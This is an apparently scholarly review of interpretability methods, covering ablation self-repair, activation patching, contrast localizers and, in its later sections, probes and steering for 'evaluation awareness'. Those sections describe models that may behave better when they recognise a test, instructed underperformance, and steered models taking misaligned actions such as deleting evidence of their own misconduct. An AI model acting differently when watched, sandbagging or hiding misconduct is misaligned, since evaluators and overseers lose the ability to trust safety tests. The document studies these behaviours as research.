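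More recent work has tried to simplify this picture. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation is already present before anyone removes anything. They asked four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the answer, and fitted

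contribution = own + γλ.

If the slope γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens. Head B in the table is a counterweight that adds 2 − 1.5λ, where λ is the dose and a dose of 1 means that A adds its usual 3. B follows this rule at every dose, so it doesn't switch on when A fails.

Of the 81 later directions (neurons and similar small units) that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation that Ahmad's group checked. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent, perhaps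 partly because the group measured a difference between two sets of answers.

This is good evidence against a switch in the cases Ahmad's group tested. It doesn't show how common counterweights are, because the group chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation is also stronger than a result from seven of ten heads can support.

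*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in Pythia-410M that points to more than one mechanism. When the researchers removed the heads that retrieve the answer from the text, backup heads contributed more. The researchers then kept the retrieval heads but removed their output from the input to selected later heads. This time the backup heads barely changed or contributed slightly less, while the heads that suppress the predicted token opposed the answer less. The suppressing heads therefore seem to respond directly to the retrieval heads' output, and the backup heads to some other change in the model. Both responses could still be linear in the dose, so one formula may describe several mechanisms.

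Components also oppose one another without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers scaled one layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell almost in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the direction the missing one would have. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup name movers.

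### Two rules for lesions

The circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda imagined, one needing both of two heads and the other needing only one, have counterparts in the brain. Friston and Price give a general rule for each. If injuries damage two regions independently, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a task needs both regions, the probability of a deficit is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

but if either region is enough, it is

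p₁p₂.

Neurologists have to wait for patients with the right injuries, but a researcher can choose which heads of a transformer to replace, so the probability that a given head is damaged is either 0 or 1. Replacing one of two heads causes a deficit if the task needs both, but if either head is enough, the deficit appears only when both are replaced.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this with an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later.

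Mueller classifies the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. This is easier to study than overdetermination because a researcher can find the first cause, remove it and see what takes its place. In overdetermination, there is no first cause to start from. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each can still be detected.

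Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such cases among the connections in GPT-2 small. They ran each circuit search in both directions, altering signals in the original prompt and restoring them in the altered one, and sorted the connections by which search found them:

| Type | Found by altering signals | Found by restoring signals | Meaning |
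|---|---|---|---|
| AND | yes | no | The receiving component needs all its inputs |
| OR | no | yes | Any one input is enough |
| ADDER | yes | yes | Each input adds its own share |

As a check, they removed either one or two connections into the same component. For the AND type, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For the OR type, removing one had little effect. For the ADDER type, removing two did much more damage than removing one. OR connections came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. ADDER connections contributed most to the output, which supports Mueller's expectation that causes usually add up.

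The OR connections may be the overdetermination that Mueller had not yet seen. Cutting one connection into a component doesn't affect the other components that feed it, so they cannot be acting as backups. But the small effect of a single cut is weak evidence of overdetermination, because the sorting had already selected connections that the altering search missed.

The three types are also less distinct than their names suggest. In the table of heads A and B, removing A causes a loss of 1.5, removing B a loss of 0.5, and removing both a loss of 3.5. If a loss has to exceed 2 to count as a deficit, only removing both heads produces one, and the heads follow the OR rule. If the threshold is 1, removing A alone also produces a deficit. Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a search that keeps too many connections in one direction makes some ADDER connections look like AND or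 OR. To address this, they kept equal numbers in both directions, but the proportions of the three types still depended heavily on the search method.

### Crossing the prompt with the component

A factorial design measures the size of an interaction without sorting it into types. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) apply one to activation patching in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. One factor is whether the model runs on the original or the altered prompt, and the other is which of those prompts the component's output comes from. The interaction is the effect of altering the component's output in the original prompt minus the effect of restoring it in the altered one.

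This interaction was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. It was also negative for the backup name movers, which makes them look unimportant when a researcher alters them one at a time. Ranking heads by the restoring effect alone instead underrates duplicate token and previous token heads, which score near zero because they matter only when other heads are also in their original state.

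How much the interaction matters depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each effect and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. They prove that the interaction must be small if the two prompts put the model into similar states, or if the later layers respond linearly. The interaction was practically zero throughout 99 of 129 small transformers that other researchers had built to run known programs. A patching method that works well on these models may therefore do worse on a trained one.

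The design takes little compute. For one pair of prompts, altering each of GPT-2's 144 heads takes 146 runs, including the two unpatched ones, and restoring each head as well brings the total to 290. But the design doesn't identify which other component is responsible for an interaction, and it can miss compensation. Suppose that in the altered prompt only head B contributes, and the logit difference is 2. Restoring head A adds 3 but reduces B's contribution to 0.5, so the logit difference rises to 3.5, a gain of 1.5. In the original prompt, where the rest of the model adds 1, altering A lowers the logit difference from 4.5 to 3, a loss of 1.5. The interaction is zero, although B made up for half of A's direct effect both times. The test would therefore miss steady, linear compensation of the kind that Ahmad's group describes.

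### Replacing components together

To detect B's response, a researcher has to test the model with both heads intact, with each removed alone, and with both removed, as in the first table. Removing both heads reduces performance by 3.5, while removing them separately reduces it by 1.5 and 0.5, so the interaction is 1.5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that with more heads, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus a separate interaction for every group of two or more.

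The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and the 26 heads in the name circuit alone have about 67 million possible subsets, so Wang's group could test only a sample. They removed the same heads from the isolated circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model did behave alike when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that made the results differ, they found some with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several kinds, and the researchers usually could not say what the heads had in common.

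Removing more parts doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by at least 4.7.

Another approach takes less computation: remove the heads known to matter, then test the others one by one. Wang's group found the backups this way. It works for preemption but provides no starting point for overdetermination. Attention patterns can also suggest candidates without any removal. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ranking heads by how strongly they attended to the right name placed a backup name mover above a control head about 96 per cent of the time. But this method requires knowing what the missing heads are supposed to do.

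### Freezing the later components

The remaining option is to prevent compensation by removing a component while holding all later ones at their outputs from the intact model. With B frozen at 0.5, removing A lowers the logit difference from 4.5 to 1.5, which recovers A's direct effect of 3. Freezing can also separate the sources of repair. Rushing and Nanda froze every later component, once with the final normalisation factor also frozen and once with it free to change, and attributed the difference in results to that factor.

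Freezing takes little extra computation, but it hides any effect that a component has through other components. The S-inhibition heads work mainly through the name movers, so they would seem to do almost nothing if the name movers were frozen. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in whole layers. Removing early layers had large effects on the answer, although the direct effects of those layers were close to zero.

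The frozen model is also in an artificial state, because B still outputs 0.5, its response to a signal of 3 from A, after that signal has gone. Perhaps no text would produce this combination. Ordinary removal has a milder form of the same problem, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of putting a model into states it wasn't trained on. They suggest freezing only the normalisation factor or replacing a head's output along selected paths. They also suggest not replacing the output with zeros, which disturbs the factor most.

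Freezing a later component can be misleading when that component erases part of what an earlier one wrote. In the earlier example, removing the first component while freezing the second lowers the logit by 1, although the two together added at most 0.3. What the first component wrote into the residual stream raised the logit by 1, but the model loses only 0.3 without it. The difference is the compensation, which a researcher leaves out by reporting only one of these numbers.

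## Subtracting activations between sets of prompts

Ablation and activation patching intervene on a model while it runs. Researchers can also record a model's activations on two sets of prompts without intervening, then subtract one set's average from the other's. The result, called a contrast direction, is a vector that points from one average to the other. This is the closest transformer counterpart of a PET subtraction, and any difference between the two sets other than the one being studied can contaminate it in the same way.

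Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model represents being tested, and compares prompts from published tests with prompts from real users. Many of the test prompts are multiple-choice questions, while users mostly write freely. Let t be the change in activation that comes from being a test, f the change that comes from multiple-choice format, and i their interaction. If a share p of the test prompts and a share q of the real ones are multiple choice, the contrast direction is

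d = t + (p − q)f + p·i.

Other features that are more common in one set add further terms. Attributing d to test status assumes that every term except t is zero. Collecting more prompts of the same kinds doesn't help, because p and q stay the same. Matching the sets so that p = q removes the format term, but part of the interaction remains. Even t may include more than the researcher wants to measure. If recognising a test always makes the model more cautious, t includes that caution.

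Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example:

| | Free text | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Real use** | (1, 1) | (1, 7) |
| **Test** | (3, 1) | (4, 7) |

Here t is (2, 0), f is (0, 6) and i is (1, 0). If every test prompt is multiple choice and every real prompt is free text, the researcher has data for only two diagonally opposite cells of the table. The contrast direction is (4, 7) − (1, 1) = (3, 6), which mostly reflects the format.

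With all four kinds of prompt, the researcher can subtract within each format. That gives (2, 0) for free text and (3, 0) for multiple choice, with an average of (2.5, 0). To score a prompt on a direction, researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the products:

| Prompt | Score on (3, 6) | Score on (2.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Real use, free text | 9 | 2.5 |
| Real use, multiple choice | 45 | 2.5 |
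| Test, free text | 15 | 7.5 |
| Test, multiple choice | 54 | 10 |

The first direction separates the two kinds of prompt it came from very well, with scores of 9 and 54. But a cut-off halfway between them, at 31.5, misclassifies both of the other kinds. The second direction classifies all four kinds correctly with a cut-off of 5.

### Sentences minus non-words

Neuroscientists often begin an experiment with a localizer, a short subtraction that finds the regions they want to study in each participant. To find the language network, they compare reading sentences with reading lists of non-words. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes the view behind this localizer as somewhat controversial. On this view, the network responds to both syntax and word meaning but is separate from the regions for perception and cognitive control.

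AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localizer to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. A unit in this study is one number in the residual stream after one layer, so Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, has 131,072 units. For each unit, the researchers compared the size of the activation at the end of the sentences and at the end of the strings, using

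t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. (This t is a test statistic, unrelated to the t in the formula for d.) They called the units with the highest values language units. The top 1 per cent of Llama-3-8B comes to about 1,310 units.

The comparison ignores the sign of the activation, so it can miss units that distinguish the two conditions perfectly. For example, a unit whose activation is −3 on every sentence and 3 on every string has the same absolute value in both conditions, so its t is zero.

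AlKhamissi's group then ablated the language units in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters and tested them on three language benchmarks. Ablating language units that made up only 0.125 per cent of all units had a large effect on performance, about 0.8 standard deviations. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen units, in three draws per model, had an effect of about 0.1. When 1 per cent of units were ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" if they were language units, and with "jumps over the lazy dog" if they were chosen at random.

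So the contrast finds units that matter, but their function is less certain, because sentences and strings of non-words differ in other ways for a language model. A tokenizer has a single token for most common words but usually splits a non-word such as "GOVING" into pieces. The researchers measured activations at the last token, so they were often comparing a whole word with a fragment. Sentences are also much more predictable. After "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY", the word "LONG" is easy to guess, but earlier non-words don't help the model guess the next one. The model was trained to predict the next token, so a unit involved in confident predictions of any kind could pass the test.

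The localizer also subtracts opposite corners of a factorial design. AlKhamissi and colleagues filled in the other two corners with new material:

| | Sentence structure | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| **Real words** | sentences | unconnected words |
| **Non-words** | sentences with non-words in place of the content words | unconnected non-words |

The brain's language network responds most strongly to sentences, less to unconnected words or sentences made of non-words, and least to unconnected non-words. The models' language units showed a similar pattern on average, and random units did not, so both words and structure seem to contribute. But the averages cover all the selected units in ten models, and the same pattern would appear if some units responded only to words and others only to structure, or if each unit responded to both.

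Crossing words with structure leaves other differences between the conditions, because real words contain ordinary tokens and a sentence is more predictable than any of the other three conditions. However, the language units also responded less to C++ code and arithmetic equations than to sentences, even with the number of tokens matched. Code is fairly predictable and contains many common tokens, so these two properties are unlikely to fully explain the stronger response to sentences.

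The ablations have a separate weakness, because the random units match the language units only in number. The researchers selected language units for having larger activations on sentences, so ablating them probably disturbs the residual stream more than ablating typical units does. Random units from the same layers with equally large activations would be a fairer control.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge another difference from the brain. People with damage confined to the language network can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe, but a model without its language units cannot do any task given in words. The ablations show that the models need these units to process text, but not that the units are specialised for language, since a model that had stopped working altogether would also fail the language benchmarks.

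*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) compared grammatical sentences with matching ungrammatical ones for 67 features of English syntax in seven models. Tokenisation and vocabulary differ far less between these sentences than between sentences and non-words. The units selected by this contrast responded consistently to new sentences with the same feature, and ablating them affected the models' syntactic performance. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, relied on overlapping units. The contrast is still confounded with predictability, because "The dogs barks" is surprising as well as ungrammatical. A unit that responds to surprise could contribute to many kinds of agreement without representing any of them.

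### Hard sums and false beliefs

AlKhamissi's group borrowed two more localizers from neuroscience, with less consistent results. One contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find the multiple demand network, which becomes more active as tasks get harder. The other is meant to find the theory of mind network, which is active when people think about what others believe. It contrasts ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an out-of-date photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story involve a wrong representation of the world, but only in the first kind is that representation a person's belief.

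If a model has something like the multiple demand network, ablating it should reduce the model's performance more on harder mathematics questions. The researchers found this pattern in three of ten models, and specialised theory of mind units in four of ten.

One reason for the mixed results may be that selecting the top 1 per cent of units always returns some units, even if none distinguishes the two conditions. Real effects should dominate the selection when each condition has 240 items and the difference between conditions is large, but chance differences between the stories have far more influence when each condition has only ten.

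A follow-up by some of the same researchers found less support for the method. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They set the top 1 per cent of units to zero and compared the effect on performance with two controls: zeroing the 1 per cent with the lowest activation and zeroing 15 random draws. On three theory of mind benchmarks and three mathematical or visual ones, zeroing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than either control. On a set of competition mathematics problems, zeroing the lowest units hurt performance significantly more than zeroing the top ones.

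They also removed one localizer's units and tested the models on the other's task. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, removing the arithmetic units did more damage than removing the theory of mind units. A comparison with random units cannot replace this one. Researchers who found only that the arithmetic units mattered more than random ones for arithmetic might have concluded that these units do only arithmetic, when the models also need them to follow stories.

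The two studies aren't direct replications, because AlKhamissi and colleagues scored the probabilities of the candidate answers, while Jamaa and colleagues asked the models to write an answer, which depends on more of the model. The paired tests on 5 or 11 models could also miss a modest effect, though such an effect would still be much smaller than the one found for language. Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader sets of stimuli. They also suggest a conjunction analysis, which would use two different theory of mind contrasts and keep only the units that both select.

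### Tests minus real use

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it seem safer than it is. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Asking the model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is, so some researchers look for evaluation awareness in its activations.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed a contrast direction for each of six sets of training prompts at each of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, giving 480 directions. In one set, the two prompts in each pair had the same question about being tested but different answers, such as "Yes" and "No". For each set, they chose the layer whose direction best separated test prompts from real ones in part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about what models know about their own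 circumstances.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the separation as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best direction from each of the six sets scored between 0.642 and 0.829. The direction from the simple question pairs, which generalised best to other datasets, scored 0.816. A random direction in the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the direction had captured something meaningful about tests rather than just exploiting a spurious cue.

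These controls are too weak for that conclusion. The sets differ in more than prompt length and special characters, and the researchers noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured. The probe also classified real mathematics questions as tests when they resembled a benchmark. The researchers had used the same dataset to pick the best of 80 layers for the real direction, but tried the random direction at only one layer.

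In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tried a stronger control on the same dataset. Among its 400 prompts, the test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the real prompts are requests from users. A classifier given only which of 725 words and word-like features appeared in each prompt separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated real use. A model could therefore separate these prompts almost perfectly without any concept of a test.

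### Crossing test status with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the format explanation by collecting prompts for all four cells of the table. The test prompts in benchmark format came from three well-known benchmarks, and the real prompts in free text were people's first messages to a chatbot. For real prompts in benchmark format, she had another model rewrite chatbot messages as benchmark questions. For test prompts in free text, she took the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark. She also matched the lengths of the two main sets, which had medians of 248 and 113 characters before matching.

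She used Llama-3.1-8B and trained linear probes, which classify a prompt by a weighted sum of its activations. Unlike a contrast direction, a trained probe uses the weights that best separate its training examples, but it faces the same confound. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probe classified as tests:

| Trained on | Test, benchmark format | Test, free text | Real use, free text | Real use, benchmark format |
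|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite corners | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four corners | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

On average, changing the format moved the first probe's result by about 97 percentage points, and changing the test status moved it by about 2. For the second probe, changing the format moved the result by about 3 points, and changing the test status moved it by about 96. Rewriting real messages in a formal academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect on the first probe, so it was responding to the template rather than the style.

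The first row is convincing evidence that a standard probe can learn format almost exclusively. The second row is harder to interpret because each corner came from a different source. The second probe could have learned to recognise benchmark questions and dialogue lines on one side, and chatbot messages and rewritten messages on the other. The test could not rule this out, because its examples came from the same four sources. Devbunova nevertheless concludes that the probe learned the context, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the result as recovering a genuine context signal.

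Her results on safety benchmarks fit this explanation. She gave both probes 920 harmful requests from two collections that researchers use to test models, and both classified every one as real use. Yet the second probe called the opening line of a dialogue a test every time, though such a line looks no more like a test than a bare harmful request does. To show that a probe has learned about tests in general, a researcher would have to train it on some sources and evaluate it on others, with the format still balanced.

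### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël kept the task text the same and varied only the words around it. He wrote six wordings that present a prompt as a test and six that present it as real use, then paired them to get 36 contrast directions for each of ten models. If all the directions measured the same thing, the choice of wording would hardly matter.

Directions computed from the same pair of framings on different halves of the task items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. 27.3 per cent of the variation in the directions was common to all the framings, 39.9 per cent was specific to the test framing, and 31.5 per cent was specific to the real-use framing.

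These shares imply that the average of 0.375 is somewhat inflated by pairs that have one framing in common. Of the 35 other pairs that any pair can be compared with, 5 use the same test framing and 5 use the same real-use framing. The expected average is therefore 0.273 + (0.399 + 0.315)/7 = 0.375, as Noël found. Two pairs with no framing in common should have a similarity of only about 0.27.

Adding more task items would not help, because a direction computed from a single item was already almost identical to the one from the full set. Averaging over framings would partly cancel the parts specific to each, but it would keep anything common to all six test framings, whether or not it was related to being tested.

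The choice of framing also affected whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size, a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed. Noël kept the test framing fixed, changed only the real-use framing, and obtained correlations between size and score of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 in four Qwen2.5 models. Across the 36 directions, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the range was similar in six models from a later Qwen family, from −0.62 to +1.00.

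Noël also designed a better random control. One of the earlier studies had released its contrast set, 204 questions that each appear with two different answers. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, the contrast direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. For the control, he reversed the sign of a random selection of these differences before averaging. The control direction comes from the same prompts and its best layer is chosen in the same way, but the differences averaged into it no longer consistently point from one kind of answer to the other.

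Noël scored each direction by how far its AUROC at the best layer was from 0.5, whether above or below. Across four models and two ways of presenting the prompts, the control directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the control in only three of these eight cases. For the largest of the four models, the control score was above 0.20, equivalent to an AUROC above 0.70. Nguyen's group reported a higher AUROC of 0.816, but they used a much larger model, on which Noël didn't run this control.

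Models may still be able to recognise tests, and Noël explicitly does not claim otherwise. *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a contrast direction that scored about 0.99 on new questions with familiar framings. On new framings with matched formats, the score fell to 0.81, but random directions, prompt length and format features reached only about 0.64. Most of the fall from 0.99 probably reflects wording and format, while the margin over 0.64 is evidence of a signal that carries over to new wording. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and also found that directions from simple contrastive pairs generalised to unseen benchmarks. Such generalisation is persuasive only to the extent that the new benchmarks lack the format cues of the old ones.

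"Being a test" may not be a single feature either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness depended on how plausible the task was but not on how realistic the scenario was. A direction that contrasts tests with real use could include both plausibility and realism, and researchers would have to vary them separately to find out how much each contributes.

### Steering with a contrast direction

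A contrast direction only records how activations differ between two sets of prompts, so it can separate the sets even if the model never uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses the direction by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction from the model's activations while it runs.

If steering with d changes the model's behaviour, something in d affects that behaviour, but steering adds or subtracts all of d's parts at once. In the invented example, subtracting (3, 6) lowers both numbers. If the model is more careful with anything that looks like an exam question, its caution might depend only on the second number, which represents the format. Steering would then make the model less careful even though t had no effect on its caution.

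Steering with random directions tests whether any disturbance of the same strength would have a similar effect, but it doesn't address this problem. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction, so it barely changes the format part. To test that part, a researcher would need to steer with f, computed from prompts that differ in format but not in test status.

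The first steering results for evaluation awareness were disappointing. Nguyen's group instructed Llama-3.3-70B to perform badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with their contrast directions recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent.

They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into parts researchers can label. The best feature recovered 25 per cent, but one for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8 per cent. A single unrelated direction can evidently have a large effect, so researchers need to try many such directions. That the contrast directions failed is also weak evidence against them, since the model was performing badly because it had been told to, not because it had recognised a test.

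Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a larger experiment on one of the AI company's own models. The researchers steered against four contrast directions and ten sparse autoencoder features. Each contrast direction came from one pair of short prompts. For example, the prompts in one pair described the situation as either fictional or real, and those in another described the assistant as either being tested in a simulated conversation or talking with a user. The researchers then measured how often the model wrote that it was being tested and how often it did something misaligned, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

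| Evaluation | Said it was a test, without steering | Misaligned, without steering | Misaligned, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the staged temptations, every direction significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Ten random features produced smaller reductions and no misaligned actions, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the highest rates of misaligned actions. It is harder to rule out for the lowest rates, because zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

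However, although the random features had the same strength as the other features, they may not have had the same strength as the contrast directions. Anthropic multiplied all the contrast directions by the same constant without first making their lengths equal. A longer direction therefore disturbed the model more, and might have had a larger effect for that reason alone.

The four pairs also differed in their baselines. In one pair, the first prompt contained a statement that the assistant was being tested, followed by a greeting, and the second contained only the greeting. The difference therefore includes the effect of telling the model anything at all about its situation. The pair about fictional and real scenarios is much better matched because only one word changes. Steering against the difference from this pair was among the interventions with the broadest effects when another model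 audited Claude in longer conversations.

Anthropic considers a confound that better matching could not remove. The directions might combine representations of being tested and of ethical behaviour. Subtracting them would then make the model less ethical, whatever it believed about its situation. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour, but does not rule it out. The wording of the prompts can't settle the question, because the contrast includes everything the words activate in the model. In one steered response, the model also deleted the incriminating files without any reasoning about it, which Anthropic says could be a sign that steering had impaired its reasoning.

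Even a clean result would not show how much the representation matters without steering. Anthropic tested whether the activity of four of the features predicted the model's behaviour in 1,000 responses from an earlier version. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment better than chance but only weakly, so they explain at most a small part of its natural variation.

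Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, avoided the problem of ethics by training a harmless difference in behavior into a model. The model learned to add type hints, short labels for the kind of data a program uses, to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model leave out the hints in evaluations too. The researchers knew this was the right result because they had created the difference. An ethical component in the direction is unlikely to explain the result, since type hints have nothing to do with ethics. The experiment shows that steering can work as intended, but a model that has learned one artificial habit may represent tests more simply than a model that has picked up many cues in ordinary training.

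In other models the effects have been small or inconsistent. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering made some models more likely to comply with harmful requests and others less likely. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

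A steering result for Claude Opus 4.6 has two possible explanations. According to the system card, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering against evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more likely to cooperate with misuse. The model may behave better only when it recognises a test, which would make it less safe in real use. Or wondering whether a request is genuine may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere, in which case it would be equally cautious with real users. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to compare the model's responses with and without steering, using misuse attempts from real conversations and matched ones from tests. If the model relies on doubts about whether requests are genuine in both settings, steering should make it more compliant in both.
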